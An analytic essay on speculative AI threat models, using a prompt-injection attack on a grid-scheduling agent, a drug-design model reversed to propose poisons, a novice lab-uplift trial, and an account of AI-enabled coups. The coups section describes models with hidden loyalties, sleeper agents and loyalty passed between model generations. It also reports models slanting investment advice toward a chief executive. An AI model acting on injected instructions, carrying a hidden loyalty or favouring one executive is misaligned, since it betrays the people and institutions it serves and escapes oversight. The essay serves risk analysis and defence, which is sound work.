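# Speculative threat models in AI risk research: what imagined scenarios can and cannot show

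## What a speculative threat model is and how it differs from a prediction

A speculative threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm that has not yet occurred could come about, including the actor, the means, the target and the missing defence. The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where engineers write down who might attack a system, and how, before they decide what to protect. In AI risk research the harms range from fraud with hijacked software to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. The discussion forum LessWrong carries a good deal of this writing. Its page *Threat Models (AI)* defines the term more loosely, as a story of how a particular risk plays out, and links to dozens of such stories published since 2019.

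Researchers, officials and companies write these accounts to find weaknesses before a crisis exposes them. A laboratory may build an experiment from one, and a ministry may turn one into a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. In both cases, the scenario helps people identify a specific weakness and then check whether it exists now. Someone who reads the same text as a prediction will ask whether it came true, which is often the wrong standard.

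### One incident in four forms

In one invented incident, a company that runs a regional electricity grid uses an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) to schedule maintenance. The agent reads contractors' inspection reports and books power lines out of service for repair. Someone inserts a false instruction into one report, the agent books three lines out of service for the same evening, and a city loses power.

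A thought experiment is an imagined case that tests an assumption or shows what follows from it, without observing anything new. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake and carries out every instruction it reads. The power grid still isn't safe, because outsiders write some of what the agent reads. So the assumption that an obedient agent is safe fails. Thinking alone can't establish whether any real agent behaves like this.

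A scenario describes one possible course of events, and its author need not claim that this course is likely. Told as a scenario, the incident takes place on a January evening in 2028, when the temperature is minus nine. A subcontractor who lost his job in December still has the password to the report template, and 400,000 people lose power for two days. These details make the story easier to discuss but add no evidence for it.

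A forecast is a claim that an event will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, by a stated time. An example is that there is a 2 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, a command from an AI agent will cut power to more than 100,000 customers of a single grid company. In January 2029, anyone can check whether this happened. One outcome can hardly show that a 2 percent forecast was wrong, but a hundred such forecasts can be tested together, because about two of the events should happen.

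The threat model leaves out the weather. The actor is anyone who can edit a contractor's report, the means is text that the agent treats as an order, and the target is the outage schedule. The missing defence is a requirement that a person approve overlapping outages. An engineer can check immediately whether that requirement exists.

People in the field seem to exaggerate when they complain that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. In their review *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found a shared vocabulary. But most of those definitions come from one tradition of organisational planning, so the agreement may not extend to people who write about AI.

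### Why not simply forecast?

Of the four forms, the forecast has the weakest basis when applied to AI, although it looks the most useful to someone allocating a budget. Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk strategy, points out that many questions about catastrophe from advanced AI have no clear set of similar events to count. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which skilled forecasters and subject experts debated existential risks for months, but the two groups' estimates for AI did not converge.

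*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Language models drafted this RAND review, and its human authors checked and revised it. AGI is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can check how accurate forecasters are about AGI, because it has not arrived.

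They still see some value in forecasting, and they rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals. They advise treating forecasts the way defence planners treat contingencies. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, above all those that nobody has prepared for.

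Sarma and colleagues also note that forecasts help shape what they forecast. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Warnings can have the opposite effect, making what they describe less likely. If the grid company reads the story about the forged report and adds an approval step, the risk of a blackout falls. If no blackout then happened in the winter of 2028, nobody could tell from that whether the threat model had been any good.

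### The two halves of an AI threat model

In his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, which present his own views and not those of his employer DeepMind, Rohin Shah defines a threat model as the combination of a development model and a risk model. The development model describes how a powerful AI system comes to exist. The risk model describes how that system then leads to harm, which in his case means existential catastrophe.

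Much of the talk consists of examples that lack either a development model or a risk model. The first is the "utility maximizer", a system that always picks whatever action scores highest on some fixed measure. Its risk model is fairly clear, since the system would plan to gain power and resources and to survive. One can even suggest remedies, such as a system that maximises less hard or one that learns its goal from human behaviour. But Shah's slide shows only a shrug for how likely a real AGI is to be such a system, because nobody has supplied the development model.

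Systems that learn by trial and reward, and language models that learn to fill in missing words, are both plausible routes to powerful AI. But without a story about how they could go wrong, researchers can't tell which remedy to work on.

Shah's candidate has both halves. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes (he mentions a pandemic), and the networks adapt competently and continue to have a large effect, but they no longer do what people want. He adds that both halves must concern the same kind of system. An author who argues that AGI will probably grow out of language models, and then describes the dangers of a utility maximizer, has not connected the two halves. Shah concedes in his closing slide that the field does not yet have compelling examples.

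Other researchers have used the definition as a test. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of published accounts, examines one argument that power-seeking AI will permanently disempower humanity. The review praises the argument for separating its claims, which makes disagreements easier to locate, but criticizes it for lacking a development model, which would explain how people came to build the system. The grid scenario needs the same explanation. If no company would ever let an agent book outages without approval, the rest of the scenario describes a system that would not exist.

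### What can happen, and how well the evidence supports it

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by the question each one answers. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", explorative scenarios answer "what can happen?" and normative scenarios answer "how can a specific target be reached?" The forecast about the grid is predictive, and the forged report is explorative. A normative scenario would start from a grid on which no single order can black out a city and work back to what the company must buy and when. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) and *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), two later studies of technology scenarios, use the same three types.

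Threat models are explorative scenarios, and problems arise when one becomes a prediction without anyone noticing. Someone who assigns a probability to each step is forecasting, and because those probabilities multiply, the whole scenario is less likely than any single step. This matters most for scenarios with dates, such as AI 2027.

Explorative scenarios still have to be plausible. In the scenario-planning literature, as *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) summarises it, a scenario is plausible if it can happen, even if it is unlikely, and all the scenarios in a set count as equally plausible. That may be enough for a workshop on business strategy, but it is far too weak a test for threats, since almost anything can happen. A more useful standard is how well the available evidence supports each step. This still doesn't give a probability, but it allows some steps to be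 more plausible than others. For example, there is a lot of evidence that language models sometimes obey instructions hidden in documents, but much less that a sacked subcontractor would think of using this against a power grid.

Good storytelling can hide the difference between a speculative threat model and a prediction. Kieslich and colleagues had 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers write short stories, with a setting, characters and a plot, about how generative AI might damage the news. They paid a bonus for the top tenth, judged on whether the stories were creative, specific, believable and plausible. They also report, from earlier work, that decision-makers trust scenarios with an easily understood plot and compelling characters. If so, that trust is a response to the storytelling and isn't evidence that the scenario is likely. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial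 Intelligence Futures*, finds a similar distortion in fiction about AI. Writers have to entertain, and they feel pressure to give the AI a body, usually a robot's, which draws attention away from networks and algorithms.

### From nuclear war to oil

Barnett and colleagues trace the method to the 1950s, when it was used in military planning, public policy and business strategy. The person most associated with it is Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force. He wrote about how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, with no record of one to extrapolate from. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book he wrote with Anthony Wiener after leaving RAND, defines a scenario, without reference to likelihood, as a hypothetical sequence of events that directs attention to causes and decision points.

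The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s its planning group wrote several scenarios. In some, the producing states restricted the oil supply, and in another, growth continued without a crisis. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leadership had already thought through a disruption.

Shell's planners had found a weakness, the company's dependence on producers who might choose to sell less, without describing the event that exposed it. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that the scenarios were about the producing states' revenues and the supply of oil, and that war was not their focus. The embargo followed a war between Egypt and Israel. This makes the scenarios a clear example of diagnostic use rather than a successful prediction. The story is weak evidence that the method works in general, because it concerns one company, it comes largely from people who had worked on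 Shell's planning, and nobody can observe how Shell would have coped without its scenarios.

Broader evidence that scenario planning works is hard to find. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain that most of the literature explains how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely supports that assertion robustly. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research and also found a shortage of studies on the influence of scenarios. Scenario planning is supposed to give planners some protection from their own biases, such as tunnel vision (attention to familiar futures only) and anchoring (too much weight on the first assumption they meet). Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing a 2023 review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, call the evidence for that protection mixed. McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to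 effective scenario planning* warns that the exercise can suffer from the same biases it should correct. McKinsey also reports that 40 percent of the people it surveyed in 2013 saw little effectiveness in scenario planning, although that figure measures opinion, not results.

However carefully planners work, they can only choose among futures that somebody has thought to include. Convergence Analysis describes one study in which researchers reduced 15,116,544 possible combinations of 14 variables to four scenarios. Any such selection reflects the people who made it. Barnett and colleagues quote an earlier scholar who called scenarios "always selective and political".

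Abdelwahed and colleagues used a computer program to make the selection, but still ran into the limit. Starting from the state of the world in January 2021 and allowing five events per story, the program generated scenarios that put five out of 15 pairs of countries at war. Three of those pairs did fight within five years. But when the team applied the program to shipping, it could not produce the 2024 switch of containers from the Panama Canal to rail, because nobody had put a railway in the model. The team worked with hindsight and presents the results as an illustration, so they don't test foresight, but the missing railway still illustrates the limit.

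### Five kinds of advantage

Most threat models rest on an asymmetry, an advantage that one side holds over another. Five kinds recur in scenarios about AI.

| Asymmetry | Definition | Example from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | One side needs far less work to reach its aim than the other needs to prevent it | A forged paragraph takes ten minutes to write, while checking every report takes a team all year |
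| Speed | One side acts faster than the other can respond | The agent books three outages in a minute, and engineers look at the schedule once a day |
| Information | One side knows something that the other does not | The forger knows which paragraph is false, and the company does not know that there is a forgery |
| Access | One side can reach systems, people or materials that the other cannot | The agent can change the outage schedule, and the contractors cannot |
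| Reversibility | One side can undo a mistake, or try again, and the other cannot | The forger can try again next month, but the company cannot take back two days without power |

The defender can also have the advantage. The grid company knows its own network far better than any outsider does, and it can switch the agent off. But authors can strengthen an imagined adversary just by writing it that way, and they tend to give it all five advantages at once. A person can measure each row of the table in hours, passwords or repair times, so a reader should be suspicious of an adversary that wins on every row, which may reflect the author's choices more than the real grid.

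### When a precaution against an unlikely harm pays

Most speculative threats are unlikely, and this alone is no reason to ignore them. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L, and that the harm has probability p over the period the precaution covers. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. The precaution pays when p × L is greater than C, or, after dividing both sides by L, when

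p > C / L

Suppose the approval step costs 10 million and the blackout would cost 2 billion. Then C/L is 0.005, and the step is worth its cost if the chance of the blackout exceeds 0.5 percent. The company can decide without thinking the blackout likely or knowing its exact probability. It only has to judge whether that probability is above 0.5 percent.

Few precautions work every time, and if this one stops only half of such incidents, the threshold doubles to 1 percent. The precaution's value depends on how much it lowers the probability of an incident. Sarma and colleagues observe that a forecast of a 20 percent chance of some event does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. A threat model can help because it shows the step at which the precaution would take effect.

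The weak point of the rule is L. The company has a supplier's quote for C, but the author invents L. If the author lets the blackout spread until the whole country's economy collapses, at a cost of 2 trillion, the threshold falls to one in 200,000. If the author then makes the loss a thousand times larger, it falls to one in 200 million. No evidence can show whether an invented event has a probability of one in 200 million or zero. If L has no limit, the rule lets any invented threat justify any cost. It also justifies contradictory costs, since a rival author can imagine that the approval step delays the repair of a power line during a storm, with equally unlimited losses.

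Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument as it applies to AGI. If powerful AI arrives early and governments are unprepared, the damage could be severe, whereas preparing too early still produces trained people and better ways of testing AI systems. On the other side, money spent on speculative threats cannot go to present ones, and clumsy rules favour large firms that can afford to comply. These drawbacks are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument that being late is worse than being early can, taken to extremes, justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

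They respond by preferring measures that are worth having in many different futures. That is sensible, but it leaves open what to do about a measure that is worth having in only one of them. They rely on unequal stakes themselves a page later, where they say that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines because being caught unprepared is far worse than building test facilities too soon. The argument from unequal stakes is respectable when C is modest and there is some evidence for the threat. The formula cannot establish the second condition, so somebody has to judge plausibility separately, step by step, before L enters the calculation. It also helps to estimate L from something outside the story, such as the cost of past blackouts. Insurers face the same problem when they estimate losses from events that have never happened.

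### Four tests of diagnostic use

A scenario is useful as a diagnostic if it specifies a mechanism and yields a claim that someone can check now, provided the check could come back negative and its result would change a decision. The scenario's usefulness does not depend on whether the imagined event later happens.

"AI could destabilise the power grid" fails the first requirement because, unlike the forged report, it has no steps that someone could examine.

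The checkable claim is usually much smaller than the scenario. Engineers can't check in advance whether a city will go dark in January 2028, but they can copy the scheduling system, put a harmless instruction into a test report and see whether the schedule changes. This test is informative even though its result may not hold on the live grid. Whether it does is a question of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test.

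The third test catches scenarios that no result could weaken. Suppose the agent ignores the planted instruction, and the author replies that a cleverer forger would have worded it better, or that next year's agent will be more gullible. Either may be true. But if the author explains away every negative result like this, a positive result would not have been much evidence for the threat model either. The simplest protection is for the author to write down beforehand which result would count against the threat model.

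The last test is whether the scenario would lead anyone to act differently. The European Environment Agency found that even well-crafted scenarios can miss their intended effect on policy when they lack support from the people who matter or have no proper place in the organisation. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as the point at which AI systems have automated more than half of AI research, but they also observe that AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without any single one changing policy dramatically. A grid company that already requires a second signature for overlapping outages, or that has decided never to pay for one, can run the test with the planted instruction, get a clear answer and change nothing.

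## A drug-discovery program turned towards poisons

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI that designs drugs. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, later wrote that they had never considered such misuse, even when working on Ebola and neurotoxins. They worked mostly on computers and assumed that security was a concern for people who handle pathogens or toxic chemicals.

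The company's software proposes new molecules and scores each one, adding points for its predicted effect on a target in the body and subtracting points for predicted toxicity. The work began with a thought experiment about what would happen if the software added points for predicted toxicity instead of subtracting them.

When they tried it, they needed a little programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. These included several known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than the known weapons. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

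The widely quoted figure of 40,000 counts predictions. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the team didn't check whether anyone could make them. Software that keeps the top scorers from a very large pool also tends to keep the molecules whose toxicity it has most overestimated, so the claim about new and deadlier poisons is the weakest part of the result. The rediscovery of known weapons is better evidence, because they were absent from the training data. But it is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the team had steered the search towards relatives of one known nerve agent, and the company had earlier used the same software to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body.

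Both men found the output disturbing and went no further, even on the computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. By stopping there, they left every later step of the threat model unexamined.

### Cheap to reverse, hard to notice

The scenario showed that it is easier to reverse the software than to defend against its misuse. Chris von Csefalvay, one of the scenario's sharpest critics, agrees that the reversal takes little effort, and estimates in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that it would take a few hours and about 100 dollars of rented computing. Defence is difficult because companies use the toxicity model to keep drugs safe, and any improvement in its ability to recognise poisons also helps the reversed software find them.

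Ekins and Urbina noticed this only after an invitation from abroad made them ask who else could reverse the scoring in their company's own product. They had spent years building models to avoid toxicity, and they describe themselves as naive about misuse. But von Csefalvay says that just about anyone in computational drug design knows that a program written to reduce toxicity can also increase it. Both accounts can be true, because a chemist may know that the scoring is reversible and still never ask who else could reverse it.

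The team described only its own company, so its account doesn't show how common it was to overlook misuse. The team asked how many of the hundreds of similar companies had considered misuse and admitted that it didn't know. A short survey of those companies would have helped to answer the question.

An attacker who wants a poison already has the idea and doesn't need such a prompt. In that respect, the asymmetry is worse than the low cost of computing suggests. But that low cost applies only to design, and an attacker with a list of molecules still has nearly all of the work to do.

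### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, made this objection as soon as the result became public. She told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice."

von Csefalvay goes into more detail. No model of this kind can reliably say whether a molecule is feasible to make at a reasonable cost, and drug companies regularly abandon promising candidates for exactly that reason. Other candidates look right on the computer and then don't work in the body. A weapon also has to meet physical requirements that a toxicity score ignores, such as staying stable for long enough to be used. Finally, he sees no real need for new nerve agents, because the existing ones are lethal enough.

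That last objection is the most serious. Urbina and Ekins could accept the others, which are about how hard the next steps are, without weakening their argument much. But if attackers have always had enough poisons to choose from, a longer list barely helps them.

The team conceded that causing serious harm still takes some expertise in chemistry or toxicology, but argued that machine learning greatly reduces how much is needed. They pointed to existing software that plans how to make a molecule, hundreds of companies that make molecules to order under weak regulation, and research on automated laboratories. They concluded that it is entirely feasible for a machine to create a chemical weapon without human help. The overnight run doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it produced only a list of molecules. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University made a more modest argument to Scientific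 American, that even if the work is hard in practice, a fast supply of candidates could speed it up. Urbina and Ekins themselves made a claim that is much easier to defend when they told the magazine that they saw the study as a first step in drawing attention to misuse.

Neither side had measured how much having information helps a person achieve a working result. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask for precise threat models of how AI adds to the risk of physical harm, and for realistic tests with proper controls. No ethics board would approve such a test with a chemical weapon, but researchers in biology have come fairly close to a realistic, controlled test.

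### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Worries about AI in chemistry and biology both assume that someone who can get the right information can then do the work. By early 2025, the information AI could provide looked very good. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, recalls that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew how much this would help a beginner working in a laboratory.

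In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for reaching the goals. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

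Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). Experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) had predicted that 27 percent would complete it with AI and 12 percent without.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out that AI helps. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. After seeing how few people finished, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a more than twofold gain. The AI group also got further through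 the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. The trial is evidence against a very large effect for people like these using that summer's models, but a modest effect remains quite likely.

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold advantage from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would double. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's forecasts, unlike the estimates of AI risk in the institute's earlier tournament. Peer pressure may have contributed, but having a shared measurement probably helped.

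Hong and colleagues list reasons why the trial could mislead in either direction. The participants had a laboratory ready to use, but a real attacker would have to set one up and obtain materials. The team also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might be better at using AI than the participants. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model.

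### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The usual explanation for why so few people succeeded is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and can't get from a text. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of knowing why one delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next. The trial offers some support for this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what the hands are doing. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became surer that it would have helped them.

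But the result for growing cells doesn't fit. The organisers expected this task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet group and 69 percent of the AI group managed it. The group averages also suggest that AI users who succeeded did so about six days sooner. Much of the failure came in other tasks, ones that also required correct answers from the model. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong."

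Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much this mattered. They looked at one task that began with choosing components, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went to the bench with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

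The 41 percent is probably too high for novices in general. People who recognised the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the comforting view that participants failed only because they lacked lab skills, a problem that better models would do little to solve. Developers can fix bad advice, and the team finds that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

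AI already gives novices a large advantage on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who had up to 13 hours with several AI models beat expert baselines on several tests. But the models often did better alone, because untrained users failed to draw out much of what the models could do. On one set of virology questions, according to Hindustan Times, leading experts scored 22 percent, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent.

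Replacing the human user with an AI agent doesn't yet solve the problem, at least when the task is to decide what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the relevant knowledge but hadn't seen that it mattered. This is a company's own small benchmark, with one attempt per task, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

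The obvious next experiment is to repeat the laboratory trial with 2026 models, but nobody seems to have published such a trial. For now, the best measurement of the step from information to practice comes from models that are more than a year old.

### What the overnight run established

Urbina and Ekins established one step in their scenario: ordinary drug-design software will propose known poisons, and plausible new ones, if someone reverses its scoring. For that step, the scenario easily passes the first three tests of diagnostic use, because the mechanism is specific, they could check it in a night, and the check would have failed if the software had returned nonsense.

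The case does reasonably well on the fourth test, whether anyone acted differently. The company said it would restrict access to its future models or offer them only through an API, which lets users send requests without getting the software itself. The owner can then limit who sends requests and what comes back. The team also proposed waiting lists with credential checks, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, a code of conduct for companies and more ethics training for computing students. They briefed the White House science office. Ekins (2024) was still presenting the case to an American government seminar two years later, in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, and it has since reappeared in a scenario for insurers. This shows that people listened, but evidence that other drug companies changed what they do is much harder to find.

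The larger claim, that such software brings chemical weapons within reach of more people, fails the first test because the team named the later steps without working through any of them. The trial in biology also gives a reason to doubt that those steps follow easily. The team said that companies that make molecules to order do few if any checks on what they are making and for whom, but it offered no survey of the companies. Such a survey would be simple to do and would not require making anything dangerous.

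Scientific American reports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology readily helps to make weapons. Von Csefalvay fears rules that hinder honest chemists without stopping a determined state. Both objections have force against broad regulation, but much less against a company putting its own product behind an API. Even a modest risk would justify that step, because it imposes little burden. However, similar open-source software is freely available, as the team acknowledged, and one company's API would not restrict it.

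## How a small group could seize power with AI

Putting a dangerous model behind an API restricts outsiders' access, but the people who run the company can still use it. At Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, those people disliked what they saw and stopped. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers people who would not stop and who have far more powerful systems. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might cope with advanced AI. The paper focuses mainly on heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies that build the most capable systems, and argues that even established democracies are at risk.

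Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out his orders, officials to run his government, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. Forethought argues that this reluctance has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that AI able to do these people's jobs would remove it. A plotter might not need to replace a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

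### A calculation with ten groups

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the check could matter. Suppose a plotter needs ten groups to comply, among them an army brigade, the capital's police and the staff of the state broadcaster, and each group complies with probability 0.8. If the groups decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If AI systems do the work of eight of these groups and always obey, the plotter needs only the other two, and the chance of success rises to 0.8² = 0.64. The plot is now more likely to succeed than fail, although nobody has become more willing to help.

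But people in a coup don't decide independently. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing power* (2014), drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers try to join the side they expect to win, so plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side convinced everyone that the plotters' troops were deserting, and the plotters called off their attack on the parliament.

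When the groups' choices depend on each other, an 80 percent compliance rate for each group is little help in estimating how often all of them comply.

| Groups that must comply | Independent choices | Refusals coincide as rarely as possible | All refuse together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 11% | 0% | 80% |
| Two | 64% | 60% | 80% |

On Singh's account, real coups are closer to the last column, where one convincing broadcast could win over all ten groups, so replacing eight of them with machines gains the plotter nothing. Human refusal may therefore be a weaker check than the first calculation suggests, and replacing people with AI may remove less protection.

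However, the replacement also changes what the remaining people expect. If everyone knows that the army's drones will obey the president, an officer who considers refusing will expect to lose, so 0.8 underestimates the chance that he obeys. Machines that everyone knows will refuse an illegal order would have the opposite effect. The calculation leaves out these expectations, which may matter more than the number of groups.

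In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) objects that seven of the eight coup attempts Singh studied closely took place in Ghana, and that Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station, which should have helped them according to Singh's theory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Presumably the crowds helped partly because the tanks' human crews had to decide whether to hurt them.

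### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

AI systems could become loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival grows. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, who is the commander-in-chief, but nobody decides which takes priority. This omission matters only when he gives an illegal order, and it is hard to fix because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal.

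A company could make a similar mistake with a system that replaces its senior engineers. If management trains the system to follow any lawful instruction, it will also comply when the chief executive asks it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, since that may not break any law.

A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought concedes that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that hiding it in a prominent system would be very difficult. It expects this to change when AI systems do most of the development work. A chief executive could then order them to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on, until it reached systems that an army had bought in good faith. If the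 army tested only the finished systems, its tests would come several generations after the loyalty was introduced.

Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems is dangerous even if no army or ministry ever installs AI. Someone with that access could use the systems to design weapons, hack into other people's computers or find legal loopholes in a constitution. AI companies already have a mild form of this advantage. Their staff use new models months before the public does, including "helpful-only" versions with few safety restrictions.

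Forethought expects the number of people with such access to shrink. Security is a good reason to keep powerful systems away from ordinary staff, but a chief executive can demand an exemption. Researchers have access now because they need it for their work. Once AI does that work, they could lose access, and very few people would then know what the systems could do.

### What someone could check now

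Forethought tells the whole sequence as a story in which the American government merges advanced AI development into one project in 2030, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI, hides a loyalty to himself in everything the AI builds, and eventually has robots surround the White House. Without these invented details, the threat model still points to facts about the present that people can check without first agreeing on a probability.

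An auditor could ask who inside a company may use its strongest model without restrictions, and whether anyone else reads the logs. The auditor could also ask who reviews the written rules that the company trains its models to follow, and whether one executive could change them alone. If nobody at the company can get an unrestricted model without a colleague's approval, the threat model applies less strongly to that company.

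Lawyers can check which laws govern military systems. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. According to Forethought, military AI today is designed only to follow instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. That arrangement doesn't cover systems that have no human operator.

Hidden loyalties are harder to check. If an audit finds nothing, a believer can always reply that the loyalty was too well hidden, so no result could count against the threat model. A fairer test is to plant a loyalty and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Forethought wants to build on a similar experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four teams discovered a goal planted in a language model. The team that failed had less access to the model and its training data. The result is encouraging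 about today's models, but it can't show whether auditors would find a hidden loyalty in a system much more capable than their tools.

Researchers can also look for loyalties that nobody planted. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company, which had to spend now for later payoffs. The models tilted their advice towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examines another bias, the tendency of some AI systems to play down controversies about the companies that made them. The investment trials weaken the assumption that a model serves the whole organisation unless someone corrupts it. Slanted investment advice is still a very long way from helping with a coup, and a model that gives such advice might refuse to help with one.

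*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter under the name nonplus (2026), is a later attempt to add the missing probabilities. It gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so it deserves little weight.

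The comparison between routes is more useful. Routes led by company executives add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government, for instance one who teams up with a leading AI company. If that is right, somebody has to watch a company's contracts with the state as well as limit what its executives can do.

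### Safeguards and who has adopted them

Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or get around security. Independent auditors would examine the models and their training data. Several people would have to approve access to unrestricted versions, and these controls would have to apply to senior executives too. A company could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that it could detect later tampering.

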